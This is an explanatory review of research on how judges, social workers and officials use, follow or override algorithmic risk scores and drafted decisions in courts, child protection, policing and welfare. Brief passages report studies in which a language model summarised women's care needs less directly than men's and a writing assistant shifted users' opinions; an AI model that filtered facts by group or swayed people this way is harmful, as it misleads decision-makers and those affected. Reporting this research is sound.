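Pooling many studies should give a more reliable answer than any one of them, provided the studies are sound. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) pooled 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people accused or convicted of crimes. Adopting a risk tool was associated with fewer people in custody, with an odds ratio of 0.63. The odds here are the chance of being in custody divided by the chance of not being in custody. If half of all defendants would be in custody without a tool, this ratio corresponds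 to about 39 per cent in custody with one.

Viljoen and colleagues call this decrease small, but a fall from 50 to 39 per cent would be larger than the overall effect in either trial. However, the effect may not be real. It was no longer statistically significant when they removed the studies with a high risk of bias, and they rate the strength of the evidence as low. Many places adopt risk tools because they already want to lock up fewer people, so custody might have fallen without the tools. The search for studies ended in August 2017, before either PSA trial had produced results.

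In the most recent review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review mainly covers research from 2010 to 2025, so it leaves out the Utah trial. It also omits Travis County and Albright's work on Kentucky.

In both PSA trials, judges made the same decision with the PSA as without it in most cases, and they often rejected its recommendation. These results don't suggest that judges simply defer to a score. But the averages hide larger effects on particular defendants. Showing judges the PSA report substantially changed the chance of release without payment for defendants with a score of 5 in Dane County or a recommendation for release in Utah.

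In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely heavily on what they call the "null result" of the Dane County trial. The PSA did not reduce misconduct or the judge's error rate, but it did change the judge's decisions, so the phrase fits only the findings about outcomes and accuracy. They also write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that was the agreement rate when the PSA was hidden. When judges could see it, the rate was 75.5 per cent, and the difference of 5.5 percentage points is the effect on decisions.

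If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail rarely changes defendants' behaviour, judges could copy the PSA's recommendation in every case without much effect on the rearrest rate. A null result for crime is a good reason to doubt that the PSA makes the public safer, but it is compatible with any amount of influence over judges' decisions.

A change in decisions doesn't show that judges have lost any independence. Utah's judges may have learned something from the PSA or used it to protect themselves from blame, and the trials weren't designed to distinguish between these reasons.

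The evidence also comes from a narrow set of places and tools. Both trials tested the PSA, several of the same researchers worked on both, and the foundation that paid for the PSA's development helped fund the research. The funding doesn't seem to have biased the results in the PSA's favour, since some of them are unfavourable to it. Virginia and Travis County used different instruments, but these were also short lists of weighted factors that staff could add up by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the high-quality studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. American judges are used to considerable discretion, and some have to win elections. The results may not apply to career judges in Europe, or to systems that give a judge a drafted decision instead of a number from 1 to 6.

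## What happens in child protection, welfare and policing?

In one Colorado county, giving child protection workers a risk score seems to have reduced harm to children, even though the workers didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. In the PSA trials, by contrast, the score changed decisions but had no clear effect on what defendants did next. Other agencies report that their staff accept nearly every output they see, but these reports are much harder to interpret than trial results.

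### The Colorado trial

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and must decide quickly which families to visit. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports, known as referrals. The teams send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

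The trial covered 4,681 children, named in 2,832 referrals, between November 2020 and March 2022. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimates the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is less than 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for 15 and 48 per cent for 20. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation. Its AUC is 0.76, slightly higher than those of the court instruments. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

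Grimon and Mills counted later hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
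| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The main result, a 21 per cent fall in injury admissions, has a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. None of the six changes is significant at the 5 per cent level, but all are in the same direction, and an index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The score probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

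### Why did children do better?

The teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or shift their investigations towards high scorers. The share of children they investigated at each score hardly changed, but they seem to have picked different children from among those with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children these teams sent them to see, compared with 6 per cent for the teams without the score. The children these teams did not investigate also had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

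Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams wrote during their discussions. When the score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The researchers infer that the score summarised a long and disorganised family history, so workers could focus more on how the new allegation fitted into it.

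Children in two families might both score 17. The first family has a long record of reports about missed school, and the new report is about the same thing. The second family's old reports concern a father who has left, and the new one concerns a boyfriend who has just moved in. The score can't distinguish between the families because it ignores the new report, but a team can distinguish between them by asking what has changed.

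This explanation is plausible but not well established. The changes in wording are small, and a statistical model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had the score did little better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.55). The best support for the explanation is that the benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills can't rule out the simpler possibility that seeing any number at all reminded workers to think about the family's history.

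The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate, but an agreement rate would not have shown this effect. If we count a team as agreeing with the score when it investigates a high-scoring child or leaves a low-scoring child alone, the agreement rate barely changed, so A1 − A0 would be about zero.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have suffered from losing an investigation. The estimated harm was still no lower than with teams that used the score at their own discretion, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but this is too strong for child harm because the difference is not statistically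 significant. There is firmer evidence that the automatic rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own.

The findings on race are less certain. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a far higher rate than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the sample included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had little more than 20 children. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 per cent, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported them as highly significant, a result Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a software command.

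### A second trial, in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. There were fewer subsequent reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

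The Northampton supervisors therefore gave more attention to the children with the highest scores, while the Colorado teams did not. The Colorado teams had a different job. They were deciding whether to open an investigation, and many of the children with high scores already had open cases or had recently been through an investigation, so another visit might have added little. A supervisor who can offer services or a placement has more to gain from knowing which children are at highest risk.

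It is less clear whether the additional placements helped the children. Fewer later reports may mean less maltreatment, but a child in foster care also no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. In the Colorado trial, hospital visits fell while repeat referrals did not detectably change, which illustrates why such reports are hard to rely on.

Both trials are evidence against the claim that a risk score must narrow an official's judgement. In Colorado, workers seem to have considered more of the case when they had the score. In Northampton, there may have been some narrowing, because supervisors may have given more weight to predicted risk and less to other factors, but they clearly didn't apply one rule to everybody. Both counties left the decision to people who could read the full records, and the Colorado score was deliberately limited in purpose,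 which its users understood.

### Ignoring a score, or explaining it away

Workers in Douglas County, also in Colorado, benefited much less from a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings held there soon after the tool was introduced. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and a randomly chosen subset of the teams could see the score.

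If the score matched what the team already thought, someone would say it "makes sense" and they would move on without questioning it. Workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and one said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They blamed a high score on old reports that the agency had already investigated, or a low one on a lack of history.

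This looks like the confirmation bias that Selten and colleagues described among Dutch police officers, but some of the workers' objections were valid. The tool did ignore the current report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a score of 1. Other objections rested on speculation that the tool was particularly sensitive to parents' drinking, and workers often forgot that it had no data on parents' criminal records.

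Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a worker who saw a score of 20 said "I don't feel comfortable" and alerted the colleagues handling an open case on the same child. Both changes led to more scrutiny. On another referral, the team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

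The researchers also found no association between the scores and the decisions, and took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. This is weak confirmation because the association was also close to zero in the larger Colorado trial, where the score did change which children the teams investigated.

The two counties may have differed because their teams saw the score at different times. Douglas County told its teams to look up the score after they had discussed the case and reached an initial view. In the larger trial, the team heard the allegation, looked up the score and then deliberated. Teams that see the score before deliberating can use it to decide what to ask about, whereas teams that have already reached a view have a position to defend. But the Douglas County procedure better protects workers' independent judgement. This explanation is only a possibility, because neither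 study varied the order at random and the Douglas County recordings come from the first weeks or months of the tool's use.

Effects may also fade, as they did in some courts. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. They report that seeing the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, with no change for high-risk ones. The effect weakened over time even though workers consulted the tool more often. The morning teams investigated 48 per cent of referrals and the afternoon teams 37 per cent. But timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers couldn't properly check whether this gap existed before the tool was introduced, and the study is therefore weak evidence of the effect's size.

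Interviews suggest that outright deference is uncommon. In *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Thomas Snow asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews probably understate deference, because people may not notice it in themselves or may not want to admit it. The Douglas County transcripts avoid this problem and also show hardly any deference, although the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

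### An algorithm that replaced managers

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment in which an algorithm replaced managers' judgement at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency brings cases against companies that break environmental rules, and its managers had always decided which legal analyst got which case. In the second half of 2023, an algorithm assigned cases to 56 randomly chosen analysts, while managers continued to assign cases to another 39. The algorithm took account of each case's complexity and deadline and spread the work evenly.

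The analysts had 1,405 cases. By the end of the year, they had finished 44 per cent of the cases in the managers' group and 38 per cent in the algorithm's group. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and between the cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. A test based on reshuffling the random assignment gives a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain the result, though it is not the most likely explanation.

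The managers seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. When they assigned cases, an experienced analyst's case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's, compared with only 3 points when the algorithm did. Most of the loss in timely completion came from complex cases, which is consistent with more of them going to analysts who found them harder. However, the managers had fewer analysts to consider than usual during the experiment, which may have improved their assignments.

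The agency also tested a gentler intervention, a suggested completion date that analysts could ignore. It raised timely completion by about 4 points, though the estimate was similarly uncertain, and it helped mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that automation works better when it supports discretion than when it replaces it. The experiment can't fully establish this because it had no group in which managers could see and change the algorithm's proposed assignments, which would have been the closest equivalent to a judge with the PSA.

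### Offices where almost nobody disagrees

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. Officers answer a list of questions, such as whether he used a weapon, and the software calculates a risk level. Under the 2025 protocol, each of the four levels, from low to extreme, has compulsory protection measures, according to Sistema VioGén's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

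Critics often point out that officers leave VioGén's result unchanged 95 per cent of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and the tool has had several versions since. Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes from the figure that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". At one point its report also gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, because every officer may have overridden the tool now and then.

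Reported rates of agreement are even higher in Poland and Catalonia. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, says that staff changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, and its estimates inform parole decisions. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2 per cent of cases.

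These are agreement rates with the output shown (A1). Nobody appears to have measured A0, so the influence of the three systems is unknown.

The Polish figure is still hard to explain without some influence. Two members of staff working separately would be very unlikely to put 99.4 per cent of people into the same one of three profiles. The magistrates in Houston had only two options, and they agreed with each other in about 55 per cent of similar cases. The Spanish figure is weaker evidence of influence. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that VioGén rated 83 per cent of women with active cases as facing little risk. An officer who thought most women were at low risk would often have agreed with the software without seeing its rating.

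Override rates can also hide disagreement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand, but doesn't mention any power to lower it. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a woman's risk is lower than her score will appear to agree with it. Officers also answer the questions that determine the score, so one who is worried about a woman can answer "yes" when in doubt and get a higher score without an override.

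The investigation also found that VioGén had rated 55 of 98 murdered women as facing negligible or low risk. These deaths are terrible failures of protection, but the number alone doesn't show that the tool is worse than an officer's judgement. About 56 per cent of the victims had these ratings, compared with 83 per cent of women in active cases. This suggests that the death rate was roughly four times as high among women with higher ratings, even though they got more protection. The ratio is approximate because the deaths and the active cases cover different periods. To judge whether VioGén helped, we would need to know how officers would have rated the same women without it.

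### A flag without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials were supposed to check an algorithm's work but lacked the information to do so. From 2013, the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model trained on past applications to pick out new ones likely to contain errors or fraud. Having a nationality other than Dutch could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, but the official got no information about why the model had selected them.

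When an official finds nothing wrong in a file the model has flagged, she might conclude that the model made a mistake or that she has missed something. If she knew what had raised the score, she could check the number of childcare hours and clear the parent, or recognise discrimination if the factor was nationality. Without a reason, she can only keep looking or ask the parent for more documents, and the more she looks, the more likely she is to find a small mistake.

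The authority could demand back a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over a mistake as small as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. This policy caused much of the harm, and it didn't come from the model. The authority also pursued families in its own fraud investigations. Even if the score had been perfectly transparent, some parents would still have faced this harsh treatment, though perhaps fewer with foreign backgrounds.

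The workers in the larger Colorado trial didn't get an explanation of individual scores either. But unlike the Dutch officials, who had an accusation without any details, they knew the score summarised the family's history, and they had that history in front of them along with a new allegation to judge.

### Summaries and drafted decisions

Summaries and drafted decisions give an official facts and reasons she would have to find herself if she had only a score, so they can influence her decision even if they contain nothing she would think to disagree with.

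The Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries is one of the few tests in a working agency. In its 2025 evaluation, the department reported that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and it removed these from the pilot. The estimated saving of 23 minutes per case does not show whether the summaries changed who was granted asylum. Part of the saving may also be a drawback, because a caseworker can discover that a summary omits a fact only by going back to the transcript, and the tool saves time by sparing her that reading.

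Language models that summarise case notes can leave out information in a pattern that no individual caseworker would notice. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025), Sam Rickman took the real case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care from a London council, changed only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and more often than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who read only Gemma's summaries might reasonably conclude that a woman needed less care than a man with identical notes, because the model had filtered the facts before the social worker judged them. Rickman did not test social workers' decisions, so the size of any effect on care is unknown.

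Rejecting a draft also takes more effort than rejecting a score, because the official may have to write another ruling rather than just make a different decision. In the earlier model of a caseworker who rejects a recommendation when q > (1 − q) + k, the extra effort k might be 0.1 for a score and 0.5 for a long ruling. She would then reject the score if she thought it more than 55 per cent likely to be wrong, but the draft only if she thought it more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. An appeals official in Nevada who reviews a drafted unemployment ruling might face a similar choice.

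Working from someone else's text may also change people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant argued for its side more often, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and an experienced official who knows the law may be harder to sway.

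Drafts have one advantage over scores because they contain claims an official can check. She can look up the date to test a draft's claim that a claimant missed the deadline, but a score of 16 contains nothing so specific. She can also keep most of the text and correct one paragraph. This makes agreement hard to measure, because she may reverse the decision by changing a few words or rewrite every sentence without changing the outcome.

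## When officials override an algorithm, are the decisions better?

In a study of 62 bail judges, about nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. In another court, the judge made fewer mistakes than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool, would have made alone. The value of an override seems to depend mostly on what information the official has that the tool lacks.

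### Noise or knowledge?

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that organisations should reduce unwanted variation between people who judge the same cases. One reason is fairness to people like the defendants in Houston, whose chances varied with the magistrate. Another is accuracy, because variation adds to error even when officials are right on average:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

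Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30 per cent. Half the judges in a courthouse would estimate it at 20 per cent and half at 40, so on average they have no bias, but their noise is 10 points and their mean squared error is 100. An instrument that always gives 35 per cent has a bias of 5 points and no noise, so its mean squared error is 25, and its estimate is closer to the true risk than any judge's.

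Scholars of street-level bureaucracy, following Lipsky, have long argued that people's circumstances vary too much for rules written in advance to cover. A caseworker who treats two similar files differently may have met both families and noticed something that isn't in either file.

These arguments are partly about different things. Kahneman and his co-authors object when two officials decide the same case differently, while Lipsky's followers defend an official who decides two cases differently because they differ in ways the paperwork doesn't show. Researchers can't easily tell from court records which of these has happened. But if judges who override a score have relevant information that it leaves out, the high-scoring defendants they release should behave better than the score predicts.

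### The outcomes nobody sees

Whether overrides improve decisions is hard to check because a court learns how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are rearrested. An algorithm would also have released 80, but they would include a few people the judge detained, and the court can't observe how those people would have behaved.

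| | Defendants | Missed court or rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, algorithm would too | 70 | 9 |
| Judge released, algorithm would not | 10 | 3 |
| Judge detained, algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Judge detained, algorithm would too | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. The algorithm's rate could be from 9 out of 80 (11 per cent) to 19 out of 80 (24 per cent), depending on how many of the ten people in the third row would have misbehaved. It is lower than the judge's only if fewer than three of them would have.

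The judge may have jailed these ten defendants for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat to a witness. If so, a researcher who assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records would make the algorithm look better than it is.

Random assignment of cases helps researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone the algorithm would release, researchers can observe how those people behave, including the kind a strict judge would have jailed.

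If no judge is lenient enough, researchers can extrapolate. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80 per cent see a misconduct rate of 12 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent see a rate of 13 per cent. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14 per cent if judges released them all.

### The early case for prediction

The estimate that an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 per cent without more crime comes from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used differences in leniency between judges. Alternatively, courts could have jailed as many people as before and reduced crime by up to 25 per cent. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

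Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges in this study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges, and its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own did. The model followed the judges' general habits but left out their day-to-day departures from those habits, so on balance the departures seem to have been noise.

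Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data and reached a more limited conclusion. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm where judges made such mistakes improved decisions, but whether it should replace every decision depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Neither analysis shows what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and rejects it.

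### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides directly in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The 2025 journal version has the same main findings.

The city's tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6. It recommended detention if the score for new criminal activity was 6, as it was in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released 54 per cent of these defendants and detained 12 per cent of those whom the tool recommended releasing. In total, they overrode 18 per cent of recommendations.

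A judge might override a tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 85 per cent of defendants, for example, the researchers compare her decisions with releasing the 85 per cent who have the lowest scores. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, her effect is zero, however lenient she is. The effect is negative if she is better than the algorithm at picking out the safe defendants, and positive if she is worse. The researchers estimated the misconduct rate under the algorithm by extrapolating from lenient judges, who received their cases more or less at random.

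About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The result was similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases also predicted her performance in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

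Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. This estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The algorithm itself did only slightly better than chance. If judges had released everyone it recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 13.8 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for releasing the same number of people at random.

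Among the defendants the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would have given a lower rate. But it would probably have led to misconduct by more people. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct per hundred defendants, compared with nearly 15 if all had been released.

The study also counts defendants as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they couldn't. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore reflect which defendants had money rather than which ones the judge considered safe. A judge who sets bail without knowing what the defendant can afford is still responsible for the result, but that is a somewhat different failing from predicting behaviour badly.

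### What did the better judges know?

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and both groups overrode it for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The groups didn't differ noticeably in experience, politics or legal training, but the more accurate judges were less likely to be former police officers.

Facts that the algorithm lacked seem to have helped the more accurate judges and misled the less accurate ones. Angelova and colleagues built models to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the less accurate judges did worse than theirs.

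The less accurate judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people a pretrial officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, though both facts did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges released about 6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts, while the more accurate judges barely reacted.

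For defendants with similar scores, the more accurate judges set money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the more accurate ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones reported giving more weight to demographic facts, especially race. Twenty-eight answers are too few to establish much, but they fit the court data.

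The study's "high-skill" and "low-skill" labels are rather generous to the first group. Angelova and colleagues call a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that she does worse than the algorithm is below 90 per cent, so a judge who is 80 per cent likely to do worse would qualify. As a group, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate about 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, but some of them probably did no better than the algorithm.

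### The opposite result in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found in data from the randomised trial in Dane County that showing the PSA to the judge didn't make decisions measurably more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made them worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people than the judge did who would have committed no misconduct without it.

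The PSA never decided a case in the trial, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. When the judge didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 20.7 per cent of defendants to whom the judge gave a signature bond. It recommended a signature bond for 9.4 per cent on whom the judge imposed cash bail.

We know how the first group behaved on a signature bond. Only about 5 per cent of all defendants were rearrested for violence. If the first group's rate was the same, the PSA would have been wrong about 95 per cent of them and right about 5 per cent, a net 18.6 more mistakes than the judge per hundred cases (20.7 × 0.9). Even if the PSA was right about everyone in the second group, that would offset only 9.4 of these mistakes, so it would still make at least 9 more per hundred cases than the judge.

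The same rough calculation is much less decisive for rearrests of any kind. About 25 per cent of defendants were rearrested, which lowers the minimum difference to about one mistake per hundred cases, and chance could explain a difference that small. In the detailed results Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024, the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only for violent rearrest.

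These figures treat an unnecessary cash bail and a missed violent offence as equally bad, though many people would consider the violent offence worse. The judge still did clearly better if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent offence. For missed court dates, the judge did clearly better only if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who didn't appear.

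Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### How can both results be true?

Angelova and colleagues compare rankings of defendants at the same release rate, while the Dane County comparison also penalizes the PSA if its threshold is too strict. An invented example with 100 defendants, 10 of whom would offend if released, shows how a tool can do worse than judges in one comparison and better in the other.

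| | Detained | Detained unnecessarily | Offenders released | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 40 | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 20 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The tool makes more mistakes than the judge if the court follows its recommendations, as in Dane County, but fewer if the court uses its scores to choose the 20 riskiest people, as in the mid-Atlantic city. Such a tool would need a higher threshold for detention, and until it had one, judges would be right to override its harsh recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't test whether the PSA ranks defendants better than the judge does at the same rate of cash bail.

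The tools and courts also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its instrument from local data and updated it several times, while the PSA is a national instrument that seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County. Dane County's judge heard from both sides. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and that the prosecutor almost never attended, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. We can't assume that nine in ten judges would do as badly after a proper hearing.

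### When the score itself was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what officials do when a tool gives them the wrong score. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. For some time, the software wrongly retrieved zeros for parts of a family's history, which made some scores incorrect. Most of these were close to the correct scores, and the workers didn't know about the fault.

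Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen for 10,946 reports up to December 2017. The workers took the tool into account. After it was introduced, the share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent in the highest-risk category and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the others.

Workers investigated families whose displayed scores were too low more often than other families with the same correct score. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated fewer of these families. The families they investigated were also more likely to need services or to have an old case reopened, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to investigate.

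The fault didn't affect scores at random, and the families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than even their correct scores suggested. So the study can't show exactly how much the wrong scores influenced workers, but it does show that workers didn't follow them blindly.

Workers may have been less successful at resisting scores that were too high. If a child's score for the risk of foster care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. When the fault wrongly triggered this rule, workers seemed more likely to investigate, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if needing approval discourages workers from disagreeing with the score.

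Fogliato and colleagues think it helped that workers still had the call and the correct records. A worker who saw a low score beside a long list of earlier investigations could tell that something was wrong. Many workers had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. If the county had shown them only the score, or a summary built from the same faulty data, they would have been much less likely to notice the error.

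This is a good reason to show officials some information that the score leaves out, even if including it would make the score slightly more accurate. It also qualifies the argument against noise, because the workers, whose judgements varied, corrected the software's mistake in some of the affected cases, while a uniform rule would have repeated it in all of them.

The workers also made investigations less racially unequal than the tool alone would have. They investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of the others. If the county had investigated the same number of reports by score alone, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent. But the 9-point gap that remained was the same as before the county adopted the tool.

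### When does discretion help?

Private information is the best reason to let officials override a score, but only if they can tell which information matters. The judges who gave weight to an out-of-state address also had private information, and using it made their decisions worse. Courts could add the useful facts to the algorithm, though this would leave judges with fewer independent ways to spot its mistakes. Courts could also teach judges which facts to look for.

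Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be hard, because a court would have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to measure individual judges' performance, and a court with fewer cases would find this even harder.

Feedback might help more officials override algorithms well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that this result comes partly from how researchers study the question. It argues that people who see the correct answer after each case can learn how far to trust themselves and the AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly report that lay people in experiments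 predicted reoffending considerably better when they got immediate feedback.

Real judges can't get this kind of feedback, because the selective labels problem affects them as well as researchers. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the private characteristics of released defendants who went on to misbehave. Judges would also need to hear about those who behaved well. Otherwise, a judge who learns that five homeless defendants missed court might start jailing homeless people, without knowing that fifty others turned up.

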